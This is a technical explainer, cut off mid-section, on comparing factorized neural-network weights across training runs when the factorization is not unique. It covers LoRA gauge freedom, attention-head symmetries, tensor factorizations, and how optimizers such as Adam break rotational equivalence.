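# Comparing weight factors across training runs when the factorization is not unique

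## Why identical layers can have different factors

Most of the numbers that training adjusts in a neural network are in its layers' weight matrices. A weight matrix W turns an input vector x into an output vector Wx. To save memory, many networks store W as smaller matrices, called factors, whose product is W. These factors are not unique, because many different sets of factors have the same product. A run is one training of a network or adapter from a given random seed, the number that fixes the random starting values. Two runs of the same network can end with factors that look unrelated even though the layers compute the same thing. Someone who compares the factors entry by entry will then report a difference between the layers that does not exist. A sound comparison first removes the differences that come only from the choice of factors, then checks whether any remaining difference is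 real.

The most familiar case is the LoRA (low-rank adaptation) adapter. *LoRA* (Hu, Shen and colleagues, 2021) proposed it as a way to fine-tune a large language model, or continue its training on a narrower task, while training far fewer parameters. The original d × k weight matrix W0 stays frozen. Training adjusts only an update BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k, and the rank r is far smaller than d or k. The adapted layer computes W0x + BAx. For a 12,288 × 12,288 matrix, a size used in GPT-3, factors of rank 8 hold 196,608 numbers instead of about 151 million. Training starts with random values in A and zeros in B, so the update starts at zero.

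LoRA also multiplies the update by a fixed constant, but *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) points out that either factor can absorb the constant. W = BA can therefore describe both an adapter's update and a layer that stores its whole weight matrix as a product.

A reduces the layer's k input numbers to r numbers, and B expands those r numbers into d output numbers. The r-dimensional space between A and B is the rank space, and the input and output coordinates are the outer coordinates. The product BA is also a sum of r components, each a column of B multiplied by the matching row of A.

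### The freedom in rank space

Take any invertible r-by-r matrix R. Then

BA = (BR)(R^-1 A),

because R and R^-1 cancel in the middle. The new A produces a different set of r intermediate numbers from the same input, and the new B reads them in a way that exactly undoes the change. Nothing outside the layer depends on the intermediate numbers, so the output is identical for every input.

A gauge transformation is a change of factors that leaves their product unchanged, and all the gauge transformations of a factorization form its gauge group. For a plain pair of matrices, the group is GL(r), the invertible r-by-r matrices; other layer types have other groups. GL(r) contains the subgroup O(r), whose members only rotate or reflect. A quantity is gauge-invariant if no gauge transformation changes it.

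The loss depends on the factors only through their product, so ordinary training does not single out one member of this family. Singh, Zaki and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Making LoRA Identifiable* that adapters from separate trainings may end up in different rank-space coordinates even with the same training procedure. R has r^2 entries, and Karuturi, Bukkapatnam and colleagues, in *The GL(r) Gauge Symmetry of LoRA*, derive r^2 directions in which the factors can move without changing the loss. At rank 16, each adapted matrix has 256 such directions.

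### The linear algebra in brief

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, which is the length of the vector you get by flattening the matrix. Cosine similarity is the inner product of two vectors divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 for vectors in the same direction, 0 for perpendicular vectors, and -1 for vectors in opposite directions. It also works for flattened matrices. *Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) applies it to the flattened products BA of adapters that had learned different ways of doing arithmetic, because the product is the same whichever factorization is used.

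The singular value decomposition (SVD) writes any matrix as UΣV^T, where U and V have perpendicular columns of length one and Σ is diagonal with non-negative entries, called the singular values. The rank of the matrix is the number of non-zero singular values. A set of vectors spans a subspace, which contains every vector that can be built by scaling and adding them. The columns of B span a subspace of the output space, and the rows of A span a subspace of the input space.

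The SVD yields a factor pair directly. *Fixed-rank matrix factorizations and Riemannian low-rank optimization* (2012) splits Σ equally between the factors, setting B = UΣ^(1/2) and A = Σ^(1/2)V^T, and notes that the pair is still not unique. Its reason is that the columns of BR differ from those of B but span the same subspace, and likewise for the rows of R^-1 A and A, so R only changes the coordinates within the two subspaces.

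### Equal products determine exactly one R

The identity shows that every R preserves the product. A comparison also needs the converse, that any two pairs with the same product are related by some R. This is true when the factors have full rank. *On Geometric Connections of Embedded and Quotient Geometries* (2021) states this as an if-and-only-if lemma, and the proof takes a few lines.

Suppose B1A1 = B2A2, where both B1 and B2 have r independent columns and both A1 and A2 have r independent rows.

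1. Because the rows of A2 are independent, A2A2^T is invertible, and A2 has a right inverse C = A2^T(A2A2^T)^-1, which satisfies A2C = I.
2. Multiply both products on the right by C. This gives B2 = B1(A1C). Define R = A1C, an r-by-r matrix, so that B2 = B1R.
3. B2 has rank r, and a product never has higher rank than either of its factors. So R has rank r and is invertible.
4. Substitute B2 = B1R into the original equation: B1A1 = B1RA2. Because the columns of B1 are independent, B1 has a left inverse, (B1^T B1)^-1 B1^T. Multiplying by it on the left gives A1 = RA2, hence A2 = R^-1 A1.
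5. If some other matrix S also satisfied B2 = B1S, then B1(R - S) would be zero, and the left inverse of B1 would force S = R.

Two plain matrix pairs are therefore equal up to gauge exactly when their products are equal. We can test this by multiplying out both pairs and comparing the results, without searching over all possible R. If the products agree, the formula in step 2 gives the R that connects the factors.

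The full-rank condition matters in practice. At the start of LoRA training B is zero, so any two fresh adapters have the same product, zero. But their random A matrices span different subspaces, so no R can turn one into the other. *Beyond Factor Aggregation* (Chen, Liu and Zhu, 2026) defines two pairs as gauge-equivalent when such an R exists, and handles a rank-deficient B by replacing r with B's actual rank.

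A trained adapter can be nearly rank-deficient. Li, Zhang and Giannakis (2026), in *Low-Rank Adaptation Redux for Large Models*, report the stable rank of LoRA updates in LLaMA2-7B. Stable rank is the squared Frobenius norm divided by the square of the largest singular value, so small singular values contribute little to it. With r = 32, it was close to 1, which means a single direction accounted for most of the update. R is still unique in theory if the remaining singular values are above zero, but when two products agree only approximately, a small error in the weak directions can change the computed R greatly.

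### Five small pairs

The five pairs of 3-by-3, rank-2 products in the table illustrate the cases a comparison method must handle. Here e1, e2 and e3 are the unit vectors along the three axes, so e1e2^T, for example, maps an input along e2 to an output along e1. The last column of the table compares each of the two columns of B with the same-numbered column of the reference B.

| Pair | Columns of B | Rows of A | Product BA | Cosines with the reference B |
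|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 2e1, e2 | 2e1, e2 | 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T | 1, 1 |
| Rotated | (2e1 + e2)/√2, (-2e1 + e2)/√2 | (2e1 + e2)/√2, (-2e1 + e2)/√2 | 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T | 0.894, 0.447 |
| Rescaled | 20e1, e2 | 0.2e1, e2 | 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T | 1, 1 |
| Weak change | 2e1, e3 | 2e1, e2 | 4e1e1^T + e3e2^T | 1, 0 |
| Re-paired | 2e1, e2 | 2e2, e1 | 4e1e2^T + e2e1^T | 1, 1 |

The reference product is the sum of its two components, (2e1)(2e1^T) + e2e2^T = 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T. This is a diagonal matrix with entries 4, 1 and 0, so its nonzero singular values are 4 and 1. Its stable rank is 17/16, or about 1.06, which is close to the level that Li and colleagues found in real adapters.

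The rotated pair is the reference turned by 45 degrees in rank space, with R = (1/√2)[[1, -1], [1, 1]]. Because R^-1 = R^T for a rotation and A = B^T in the reference, the new rows of A are the same vectors as the new columns of B. The product is half the sum of (2e1 + e2)(2e1 + e2)^T and (-2e1 + e2)(-2e1 + e2)^T. The mixed terms e1e2^T and e2e1^T appear with opposite signs in the two and cancel, leaving the reference product, 4e1e1^T + e2e2^T. In the rescaled pair, R is diagonal with entries 10 and 1, so the first column of B is 20e1 and the first row of A is 0.2e1^T, and their product is still 4e1e1^T.

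The first column of the reference B, 2e1, has cosine 2/√5 = 0.894 with the first column of the rotated B. The second column, e2, has cosine 1/√5 = 0.447 with its counterpart. Someone who saw only these two numbers might conclude that the second component had changed substantially between runs, even though the layer is the same. A rotation of 90 degrees would bring both cosines to zero and still leave the product unchanged.

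Rescaling leaves the cosines at 1, but it changes any measure that depends on length. The Frobenius distance between the reference B and the rescaled B is 18, although the products are identical. A small change to the first row of A also changes the product ten times as much in the rescaled pair, because B multiplies it by 20 instead of 2. Mandica, Brzozowski and colleagues (2026), in *GPart*, point out more generally that the map from LoRA's factors to its update does not preserve distances, and that how much it stretches them depends on the current values of the factors.

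The last two pairs compute something different from the reference. Weak change sends an input along e2 to e3 instead of e2 and leaves the stronger component unchanged. Re-paired keeps the reference B but attaches its columns to the wrong inputs, so it maps e1 to e2 and e2 to 4e1. The column cosines of B are still both 1. This naive measure therefore wrongly flags the rotated pair as different and misses the change in the re-paired one.

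Claims about single components also depend on the choice of factors. Deleting the first component of the reference pair changes the product by 4 in Frobenius norm, and deleting the second changes it by 1. In the rotated pair, deleting either component changes the product by 2.5. A ranking by importance would put one component above the other in the reference pair but tie them in the rotated pair. *Same Function, Different Gradients* proves that, under the conditions of its theorem, a suitable choice of factors can make the effect of deleting one component any size from the smallest non-zero singular value upwards, while the full product stays fixed.

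### What two runs have in common

How much freedom a comparison must remove depends on where the factors come from. Two adapters on the same frozen base share their outer coordinates. For example, input coordinate 5 of a given layer has the same meaning in both, because the same frozen network supplies it. Adapters in earlier layers shift the values somewhat but do not relabel the coordinates. One can therefore compare the products of their factors entry by entry, and only the rank space needs alignment.

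The products can also differ between training runs. *Scaling Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning for Brain Encoding* (2026) compares adapters from 15 seeds and finds a cosine of 0.026 between the updates of two seeds. Yet when the seeds share one readout, the final stage that turns activations into predictions, their predictions correlate at 0.934. Gauge freedom cannot explain the low cosine, because the cosine compares the products, which gauge freedom leaves unchanged. The paper attributes it to the rows of A staying close to their random starting subspace, which differs from seed to seed. Equal products guarantee equal function, but different products can also give similar outputs on the inputs that a network actually receives.

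The paper also claims that any two seeds will be nearly perpendicular regardless of what they compute, which looks too strong. *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry* (2026) reports a mean cosine of 0.424 between updates from distinct runs on the same base and task. A shared starting value of A could explain the difference, so it is worth checking for one before interpreting such a cosine. In *Rethinking Parameter Sharing for LLM Fine-Tuning with Multiple LoRAs*, Ban and Ji (2025) trained adapters on LLaMA2-7B with identical and with different starting values and compared the subspaces of the factors. The A matrices were very similar across two different tasks when they started from the same values, but showed little similarity when they started from different values, even on the same task. Starting values probably don't explain all of the similarity, since Hu and colleagues had found partial overlap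 between the A subspaces of two seeds in GPT-3, with more overlap in the attention layer's query matrix than in its value matrix.

Checkpoints of one run, copies saved at different moments of the same training, have even more in common. They share the outer coordinates and descend from the same initial factors, so their rank-space coordinates usually correspond closely if the checkpoints are not far apart. Ban and Ji compared an adapter after its second training step (B is still zero at the very start) with the same adapter at the end. A had hardly moved, while B had changed a great deal. The gauge freedom remains within a run, though, so over a long stretch of training a change in the raw factors may still be partly a change of coordinates.

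Networks trained from scratch do not share even the outer coordinates. Hidden unit 7 in one network may have the same function as unit 203 in the other, so the rows and columns of the products BA come in a different order. Two such networks can compute the same function while their products differ, so testing whether the products are equal is informative only after aligning the outer coordinates. Adapters on different base models roughly illustrate the effect. In *Backbone-Specific LoRA Geometry*, the mean cosine between updates for the same task falls from 0.424 on a shared base to 0.000178 across different bases, which is lower even than the 0.0142 between different tasks on a shared base. Different base models may differ in more than the order of their units, so the figure does not isolate the effect of the missing coordinates, but a cosine near zero between such models is very weak evidence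 about whether the adapters learned the same thing.

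## Working out which changes of factors the layer allows

A comparison of factors starts with the layer's gauge group, which determines which differences are only changes of coordinates. If the group is too small, equivalent factors look different. For example, allowing only reordering and rescaling of components would classify the rotated pair as different from the reference pair, although their products are equal. Real differences are hidden when the group is too large. Aligning B and A with unrelated invertible matrices would match the re-paired factors to the reference perfectly, although the two layers compute different things.

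Zhao, Walters and Yu (2025), in *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces*, separate transformations that preserve a network's output on every possible input from those that preserve it only on some data. A gauge group may contain only transformations that work for every input. They also note that the full group is often hard to characterize, so researchers usually work with known subgroups. A group taken from the literature can therefore be too small for a particular network, and it is worth running two numerical checks:

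- To find out whether the group is too large, apply a random member of it to the factors and compare the outputs. *Same Function, Different Gradients* does this before each of its audits and records the largest change in any output. A change beyond rounding error rules the group out.
- To find out whether the group is too small, compute the Jacobian of the map from factors to product, which is the matrix of all its partial derivatives. The number of factor entries minus the rank of the Jacobian is the number of directions in which the factors can move without changing the product, at typical weights. If this number exceeds the number of free parameters in the group, the group is incomplete. The check cannot detect discrete changes such as swapping two units.

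### Matrix pairs

For a plain pair W = BA of rank r, the factors have r(d + k) entries and the Jacobian has rank r(d + k - r). The difference is r^2, the number of free parameters in GL(r). If the layer computes B(Ax + b), where b is a bias in rank space, then R^-1 has to act on b as well as A.

A nonlinear function between the two matrices makes the group of allowed changes much smaller, because a change made before the function must have an equivalent after it. ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, allows only reordering and positive rescaling of the r inner units, so r free parameters remain. For tanh, Zhao and colleagues list only reorderings and sign flips. Aligning two ordinary network layers with GL(r) would therefore hide real differences.

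### Attention heads

An attention head lets each token, or piece of text, collect information from other tokens. It turns one token's vector x_i into a query W_Q x_i and another's vector x_j into a key W_K x_j. The pair's score is the inner product of the query and the key, x_i^T W_Q^T W_K x_j. A softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head then uses these weights to compute a weighted sum of the values W_V x_j and multiplies it by W_O.

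An attention head uses W_Q and W_K only through W_Q^T W_K, and W_V and W_O only through W_O W_V. Each product has inner dimension d_h, the head dimension, so any matrix in GL(d_h), the group of invertible d_h × d_h matrices, can change the two factors without changing their product. This matrix can be chosen independently for each of the head's two products. In the query-key pair, an invertible S changes W_Q to S W_Q and W_K to S^-T W_K, where S^-T is the transpose of the inverse. Reordering the heads also leaves the layer's output unchanged, as long as each head's four matrices move together.

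The query-key pair allows any invertible matrix S, because applying S to the queries and S^-T to the keys preserves their inner product. Some papers allow only O(d_h). François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, do so because a general invertible matrix changes the inner product, which is true if the same matrix acts on both queries and keys. O(d_h) is too small because no rotation can undo multiplying W_Q by 10 and dividing W_K by 10, which leaves every output unchanged. Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam (2026), in *Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training*, count 580,608 rotational directions in the 124-million-parameter GPT-2, which has 144 heads of dimension 64. Allowing GL(64) for both the query-key and value-output pairs raises the count to 1,179,648.

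The layer also allows some changes to its biases. A key bias adds the same number to every score for a given query, which does not change the softmax weights, so two runs can have completely different key biases and compute the same function. A value bias adds a constant vector to the output, which a change in the layer's output bias can offset.

Rotary position embedding (RoPE) removes most of the query-key freedom. It divides the d_h coordinates of queries and keys into d_h/2 planes and rotates the vectors in each plane by an angle proportional to the token's position, at a different speed for each plane. The score then depends on W_Q^T Θ(n) W_K, where n is the distance between the tokens and Θ(n) contains the rotations for that distance. S preserves the scores only if S^T Θ(n) S^-T = Θ(n) for every n. When all speeds differ, the only solutions rotate each plane by its own angle and scale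 it by its own factor. This leaves d_h free parameters instead of d_h^2, or 128 instead of 16,384 when d_h is 128. Key biases no longer cancel, because their effect depends on distance. The value-output pair keeps its full GL(d_h), since RoPE does not act on it. The slowest planes barely rotate over a short text, so mixing them changes the scores only slightly, and two runs may still differ by an approximate gauge transformation that mixes these planes.

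In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key head and one value head. All the query heads in a group must use the same S because they are multiplied with the same keys, and the same constraint holds on the value side. There is therefore one set of free matrices per group instead of one per head. A RoPE layer with 32 query heads in eight groups and d_h = 128 has 1,024 free query-key parameters and 131,072 free value-output parameters, both a quarter of what they would be without sharing. Query heads can be reordered within a group, and so can whole groups within the layer, but a query head cannot move to another group on its own.

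### Tensor factorizations

Some layers store their weights as a tensor, an array with three or more indices, or modes. A convolution kernel, for example, has modes for output channels, input channels and spatial positions. The Tucker factorization writes a three-mode tensor as

T_ijk = Σ_abc G_abc U_ia V_jb W_kc,

where U, V and W are factor matrices and G is a smaller tensor called the core. Multiply U on the right by any invertible matrix, and multiply the core along its first mode by the inverse. The two cancel, as R and R^-1 do in a matrix pair. The same works independently for V and W, so the gauge group has one invertible matrix per mode, with R1^2 + R2^2 + R3^2 free parameters for ranks R1, R2 and R3. For ranks of 8 in each mode, that is 192.

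The argument depends on a core that can take any values. The canonical polyadic (CP) factorization amounts to a Tucker factorization with a diagonal core, and most invertible matrices would destroy the diagonal form. It writes the tensor as a sum of r components,

T_ijk = Σ_s A_is B_js C_ks,

with each component made of one column from each of A, B and C. Borsoi, Usevich and Clausel (2025), in *Low-Rank Tensor Decompositions for the Theory of Neural Networks*, contrast the two: Tucker factors are not unique, while CP factors are unique under mild conditions, apart from the order of the components and the scaling within each one. If α, β and γ scale the three columns of a component, then αβγ = 1, so each component has two free parameters. Once the group is this small, comparing two runs becomes a matter of matching components.

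The classic condition for this is Kruskal's theorem, which Dreesen, Ishteva and Schoukens (2014), in *Decoupling Multivariate Polynomials Using First-Order Information*, state as

k_A + k_B + k_C ≥ 2r + 2.

Here k_A is the k-rank of A, the largest number k such that every set of k columns is linearly independent. The ordinary rank is the largest k such that at least one set of k columns is linearly independent. A matrix with 50 columns can have rank 49 but k-rank 1 if two of its columns are proportional.

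For a 2 × 2 × 2 tensor with r = 2, let A and B both have the columns e1 and e2, and let C have the columns (1, 1) and (1, 2). None of the three matrices has proportional columns, so all three k-ranks are 2. Their sum is 6, which equals 2r + 2, so the condition holds with equality.

We can verify the uniqueness directly. Fixing the third index at k = 1 gives the identity slice I, and fixing it at k = 2 gives the slice diag(1, 2). Suppose other factors A', B' and C' give the same tensor. Then A' E1 B'^T = I and A' E2 B'^T = diag(1, 2), where E1 and E2 are diagonal matrices made from the rows of C'. Solving the first equation for B'^T and substituting into the second gives A' (E2 E1^-1) A'^-1 = diag(1, 2). The columns of A' are therefore eigenvectors of diag(1, 2). Since its eigenvalues differ, these columns must be multiples of e1 and e2, in some order.

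If we change the second column of C to (1, 1), both slices become the identity, k_C falls to 1, and the sum falls to 5. Any invertible A' then works if B'^T is its inverse. The tensor no longer determines the two components, so the factors again have the full GL(2) freedom of a matrix pair.

For a convolution kernel with 64 output channels, 64 input channels and nine spatial positions, typical factors satisfy Kruskal's condition for up to 67 components. The condition is sufficient for uniqueness but not necessary. For 10 × 10 × 10 tensors, it covers at most 14 components, while newer results reviewed by Borsoi and colleagues guarantee uniqueness for almost all tensors with up to 34. These guarantees apply only to factorizations of exactly the same tensor. As Dreesen and colleagues point out, uniqueness does not prevent an optimization from stopping at a local minimum, so two runs can still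 find different tensors.

### Bilinear layers and polynomial networks

A bilinear layer computes D((Ux) * (Vx)), where * multiplies two vectors entry by entry. In *A technical note on bilinear layers for interpretability*, Sharkey (2023) shows that linear operations and a third-order tensor can express such a layer, although its output is not linear in x. The tensor's entries are Σ_s D_is U_sj V_sk, so D, U^T and V^T are the factors of a CP factorization with one component per hidden unit.

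Each hidden unit computes (u·x)(v·x), where u and v are its rows in U and V. Three changes to the factors always preserve the layer's output. The units can be reordered. Within a unit, one can multiply u by α and v by β and divide the unit's column of D by αβ, which gives two free parameters per unit. One can also exchange u and v in any unit independently of the others, so a comparison that only tries swapping all of U with all of V misses some of the allowed exchanges.

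Kruskal's condition does not rule out further freedom in this layer. Because x enters twice, the function determines only the part of the tensor that is symmetric in the two input modes, and many tensors share that part. Take a layer with the outputs x1^2 - x2^2 and x1x2. It can compute them with one unit for (x1 - x2)(x1 + x2), another for x1x2, and D equal to the identity. All three k-ranks are 2, so Kruskal's condition holds. But the layer could equally well replace the first unit with

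(x1 + 2x2)(x1 - x2/2) = x1^2 + 1.5x1x2 - x2^2

and subtract 1.5 times the second unit in the first output. No reordering, rescaling or exchange connects the two versions. They belong to a continuous family, because x1^2 + c x1x2 - x2^2 factors into two real linear terms for every c.

This cannot happen under a stronger condition, that the m columns of D are linearly independent and so are the 2m rows of U and V taken together. Each unit of any other m-unit factorization is then a linear combination of the original units. A unit corresponds to a symmetric matrix of rank at most 2, while a combination of two or more of the original units has rank at least 4, so each new unit must be a multiple of one original unit. A product of two linear terms determines those terms up to scale and order. But the condition requires at least 2m inputs and m outputs, and such layers in language models usually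 have more hidden units than inputs, so the Jacobian check is the practical alternative there.

Some weight values allow additional changes of factors. If two units share the same u, their joint output is (u·x) times the product of their columns of D and their rows of V, applied to x. Any GL(2) change between those two matrices is then allowed again. If two units have proportional columns in D, only a weighted sum of their products matters. For example, x1^2 + x2^2 stays the same if we rotate x1 and x2 together. A SwiGLU layer, the variant common in current language models, applies a nonlinear function to one of its two branches, so it permits no exchange of the branches and only one free scale per unit.

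*Identifiability of Deep Polynomial Neural Networks* (Usevich, Borsoi and colleagues, 2025) gives theorems for a related case, networks that raise each hidden unit to a fixed power q. A two-layer network of this kind computes W2(W1x)^q. Reordering the hidden units preserves the function, as does multiplying a row of W1 by α and dividing the matching column of W2 by α^q. A network is globally identifiable if, for almost all weights, these are the only changes that preserve the function. It is finitely identifiable if other solutions may exist, but only finitely many up to these changes. Two runs of a finitely identifiable network can therefore compute the same function with factors that no known gauge transformation connects.

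For d0 inputs, d1 hidden units and d2 outputs, a sufficient condition for global identifiability is

q ≥ (2d1 - min(d2, d1)) / (min(d1, d0) - 1).

With three inputs, two hidden units and two outputs, the right-hand side is 2, so squaring is enough. With a single output, the condition requires at least the third power, which is consistent with the fact that rotating the inputs leaves x1^2 + x2^2 unchanged. Usevich and colleagues also prove that a deep network without biases is finitely identifiable if every block of two successive layers is finitely identifiable when its number of inputs is reduced to the narrowest width up to that point.

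These theorems do not carry over to bilinear layers. One can write a bilinear unit as a difference of two squares, ((u + v)·x)^2/4 - ((u - v)·x)^2/4, but the two squares have opposite output columns. The theorems hold for almost all weights, and weights with such paired columns are among the exceptions.

### When the rank is set too high

The groups above are for a layer that uses its full rank. Suppose an adapter with r = 16 has learned a product of rank 8, with B at rank 8 and A still at rank 16. A change of coordinates in rank space can then set eight columns of B to zero. The eight rows of A that multiply those columns have no effect on the product, so they can take any values. If A has rank 8 instead, the roles are reversed. In general, if the product has rank s < r, there are at least r^2 + (r - s)(min(d, k) - r) free directions. For a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix with r = 16 and s = 8, that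 is at least 32,896, compared with 256 at full rank.

Two runs can therefore compute exactly the same thing while half of their rows in A are unrelated. Reducing each pair to the actual rank of its product before comparing fixes this. Trained adapters rarely have singular values of exactly zero, but directions with very small singular values behave almost the same way. Li and colleagues found adapters with a stable rank near 1, and these probably have many such directions. CP factorizations have a similar problem. If an extra component has a zero column, its other two columns can be anything. Above a certain number of components, the factorization is also not unique for typical tensors.

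The table lists the groups for typical full-rank weights without biases. Its last column counts only continuous parameters, so it excludes reorderings, sign flips and exchanges.

| Layer | Gauge group | Free parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Matrix pair of rank r | GL(r) | r^2 |
| Matrix pair with balanced factors | O(r) | r(r - 1)/2 |
| Two matrices with ReLU between them, r units | Reordering and positive scaling of units | r |
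| Attention with h heads | GL(d_h) for query-key and for value-output in each head; reordering of heads | 2h d_h^2 |
| Attention with h heads and RoPE | One rotation and one scale per plane for query-key, GL(d_h) for value-output, in each head; reordering of heads | h(d_h + d_h^2) |
| Grouped-query attention with g groups and RoPE | As with RoPE, but once per group; reordering within groups and of groups | g(d_h + d_h^2) |
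| Tucker with ranks R1, R2, R3 | One invertible matrix per mode | R1^2 + R2^2 + R3^2 |
| CP with three modes and r components, under Kruskal's condition | Reordering and scaling of components | 2r |
| Bilinear with m units | Reordering, scaling, and exchange of u and v in each unit; more in the cases described above | 2m |
| SwiGLU with m units | Reordering and one scale per unit | m |
| Polynomial, two layers with m hidden units, if identifiable | Reordering and scaling of units | m |

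### What training does to the freedom

The gauge group describes which factors give the same function, but training can still favour some of these factors over others. Weight decay is the simplest example. In its basic form, it shrinks the weights by adding a multiple of ||B||^2 + ||A||^2 to the loss. Rotations in rank space leave this sum unchanged, but other members of GL(r) do not. The sum is 10 for both the reference pair and the rotated pair, and 402.04 for the rescaled pair.

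Changing the factors by R = I + εX, with ε small, keeps their product fixed and changes the penalty to first order by 2ε tr(X(B^T B - A A^T)), where tr, the trace, is the sum of the diagonal entries. At a minimum this change must be zero for every X, which requires B^T B = A A^T, the definition of balanced factors. If R turns one balanced pair of full rank into another, then M = RR^T must satisfy M(B^T B)M = B^T B. The only positive definite solution is M = I, so R is orthogonal. Balanced factors can therefore still be changed by any R in O(r), which at rank 16 leaves 120 free parameters instead of 256.

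How close training comes to balance depends on how long weight decay acts. Under gradient flow, the limit of gradient descent with very small steps, the imbalance B^T B - A A^T stays constant without weight decay. With a decay of strength λ, it shrinks by the factor e^(-2λt), where t is the learning rate times the number of steps. A LoRA adapter starts unbalanced because B is zero and A is not. With a learning rate of 0.0001, a decay of 0.01 and 10,000 steps, the imbalance shrinks by only 2%, so one should measure balance rather than assume it. *Same Function, Different Gradients* found that the paired projections in eight public checkpoints were somewhat unbalanced in scale and that equalizing their norms required corrections between 0.837 and 1.077.

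The effect of rotating the factors also depends on the optimizer. With gradient descent, if we rotate the starting factors, the gradients rotate with them, and the product is the same at every step. Adam, the most common optimizer for language models, divides each entry of the averaged gradient by a running estimate of that entry's typical size, so its updates depend on the coordinates. Adam's first step is close to the sign of each entry, so a gradient row (2, 1) gives the update (1, 1). If we rotate the row by 45 degrees with the R of the rotated pair, it becomes (3, -1)/√2 and gives the update (1, -1). Rotating this update back gives (√2, 0), which points 45 degrees away from (1, 1). The two runs therefore start with the same function but differ after one step. Signed permutations do not cause this problem, because reordering entries and flipping their signs does not change their sizes.

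*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) works out which optimizers share this problem. If an update depends only on the current gradient matrix G, it respects rotations exactly when it has the form H(GG^T)G, where H is a matrix that depends only on GG^T. This is because replacing G with GQ, for an orthogonal Q, leaves GG^T unchanged. Gradient descent has this form. Muon, which sets the non-zero singular values of the averaged gradient to 1, also respects rotations, as do Shampoo and a version of Adam with a single shared step size. Standard Adam, RMSProp, signSGD, Lion and Adafactor do not respect rotations.

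Singh tested nine optimizers, without weight decay, on recovering a 40 × 40 matrix of rank 3 from too few measurements to determine it. Many matrices fit such data perfectly, so the result shows which solution each optimizer tends to reach. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, every run of the rotation-respecting optimizers had a relative error of at most 0.313, and every run of the others had at least 0.337. Adam's error stayed between 0.56 and 0.58 across two orders of magnitude of learning rate. Gradually changing Adam into the version with one shared step size reduced the error from 0.570 to 0.201.

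The symmetry is only part of the explanation. One optimizer that respects rotations reached an error of 0.61, worse than Adam. A sign-based optimizer recovered the matrix almost perfectly when the learning-rate decay was long enough. A variant of Adam that respected rotations but kept different step sizes for different rows closed only about 30% of the gap. *Symmetry-Compatible Principle for Optimizer Design* (2026) suggests, as one mechanism, that coordinate-wise methods tend to add high-rank noise even when the gradient has low rank.

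In the experiment most relevant to comparing runs, Singh trained pairs of transformers that started with the same function and differed only by a rotation in each head. The copies remained indistinguishable under gradient descent, but under Adam they separated at the first step, by about four orders of magnitude more than copies that differed by a perturbation of 10^-7. By the end of training with Adam, the relative Frobenius distance between their products W_Q^T W_K was 56%. Singh found the same separation at the first step in LoRA adapters. A gauge transformation at the start of training can thus become a real difference between the products by the end, and no alignment should remove it.

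The gauge group depends on the layer, which computes the same function after any R in GL(r), whichever optimizer produced its factors. Comparing runs trained with Adam therefore requires considering all of GL(r), not only signed permutations. Neither Adam nor gradient descent keeps runs equivalent under every change in GL(r). For example, if we multiply B by c and divide A by c, the step in B would have to grow by a factor of c to keep the two runs equivalent. Under gradient descent the step shrinks by that factor, because the gradient of B does, and under Adam it stays roughly the same size.

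Shirodkar (2026), in *Dead-Direction Conditioners*, modifies Adam so that it respects several gauge groups, including rescaling and the rotation of attention heads. The method separates the part of the gradient that lies along gauge directions from the rest and gives each gauge direction a single scale. On a language model trained well past fitting its data, the gap between validation and training loss was 0.67, compared with 5.88 for AdamW, the usual version of Adam with weight decay. A vision transformer reached a validation loss of 1.71 instead of 2.12. If such optimizers become common, the choice of starting coordinates will affect the final product of the factors less, but the factors themselves will still need alignment.

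### Designs that break the symmetry on purpose

One can also change the training so that rotated factors no longer give the same loss. Silverstein and colleagues add random biases to the queries and values in every head. Training must not adjust these biases, because learned biases could rotate along with the weights. Each batch gets new biases, because a single fixed direction would still permit every rotation around itself. Breaking the whole rotation group of a d-dimensional space takes at least d independent directions, which the changing biases supply.

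They trained 124-million-parameter GPT-2 models on 500 million tokens with four optimizers. The table gives the best (lowest) validation loss from two seeds. ECD is an energy-conserving optimizer that needs less memory than Adam, SGDM is gradient descent with momentum, and SOAP runs Adam in rotated coordinates derived from Shampoo.

| Optimizer | Standard attention | With random query and value biases |
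|---|---|---|
| ECD | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| SGDM | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The three optimizers that at least approximately respect rotations improved, and AdamW became worse. We would expect this if AdamW already breaks the symmetry through its own coordinates, but two seeds are little evidence. The benefit also depends on the rest of the network. With GELU, a more common activation function for GPT-2, ECD improved by 0.03 on average, compared with 0.49 in the main setup. Accuracy on a set of logic puzzles did not improve significantly.

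The biases give one direction in each head a similar meaning across runs. In all 12 ECD models that Silverstein and colleagues examined, the keys of words that typically start a sentence aligned with the mean query bias. But the finished model uses only the mean biases, so much of the freedom to change the factors returns after training. If the mean value bias is zero, the value-output pair has its full GL(64), and the query-key pair allows every invertible matrix that leaves the mean query bias unchanged. Whether the factors of two such runs correspond directly is therefore an empirical question, and the group of changes that preserve the finished model's function is still the safe choice.

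*Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues) proposes Low-Rank Variational Dropout for LoRA. Training learns a probability distribution over the adapter's weights, with a separate uncertainty for each direction in rank space and no correlations between directions. Rotating the factors would mix directions with different uncertainties and create correlations that this distribution cannot represent, so the training objective favours particular axes. The method can then switch off directions that the data do not support, which also determines the adapter's rank. In the paper's experiments, the method, BayesLoRA, produced a stable rank structure aligned with the dominant singular directions of the update. Its accuracy was competitive with strong rank-pruning methods, and it needs only about r additional parameters. Reordering the directions together with their uncertainties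 still leaves the objective unchanged, so comparing two such adapters would require at least matching their components.

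## Comparing what the choice of factors cannot change

Gauge-invariant quantities can be compared across two runs without aligning the factors. They take little compute, so they should come first. If they differ between the runs, the products also differ, and no rotation or matching of the factors in rank space can remove that difference. The comparison requires shared outer coordinates, which two adapters on the same base model have.

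### Distance and cosine between products

The most direct comparison is between the products W1 = B1A1 and W2 = B2A2. Their inner product is the sum of their entries multiplied pairwise, and we can compute it without forming either matrix:

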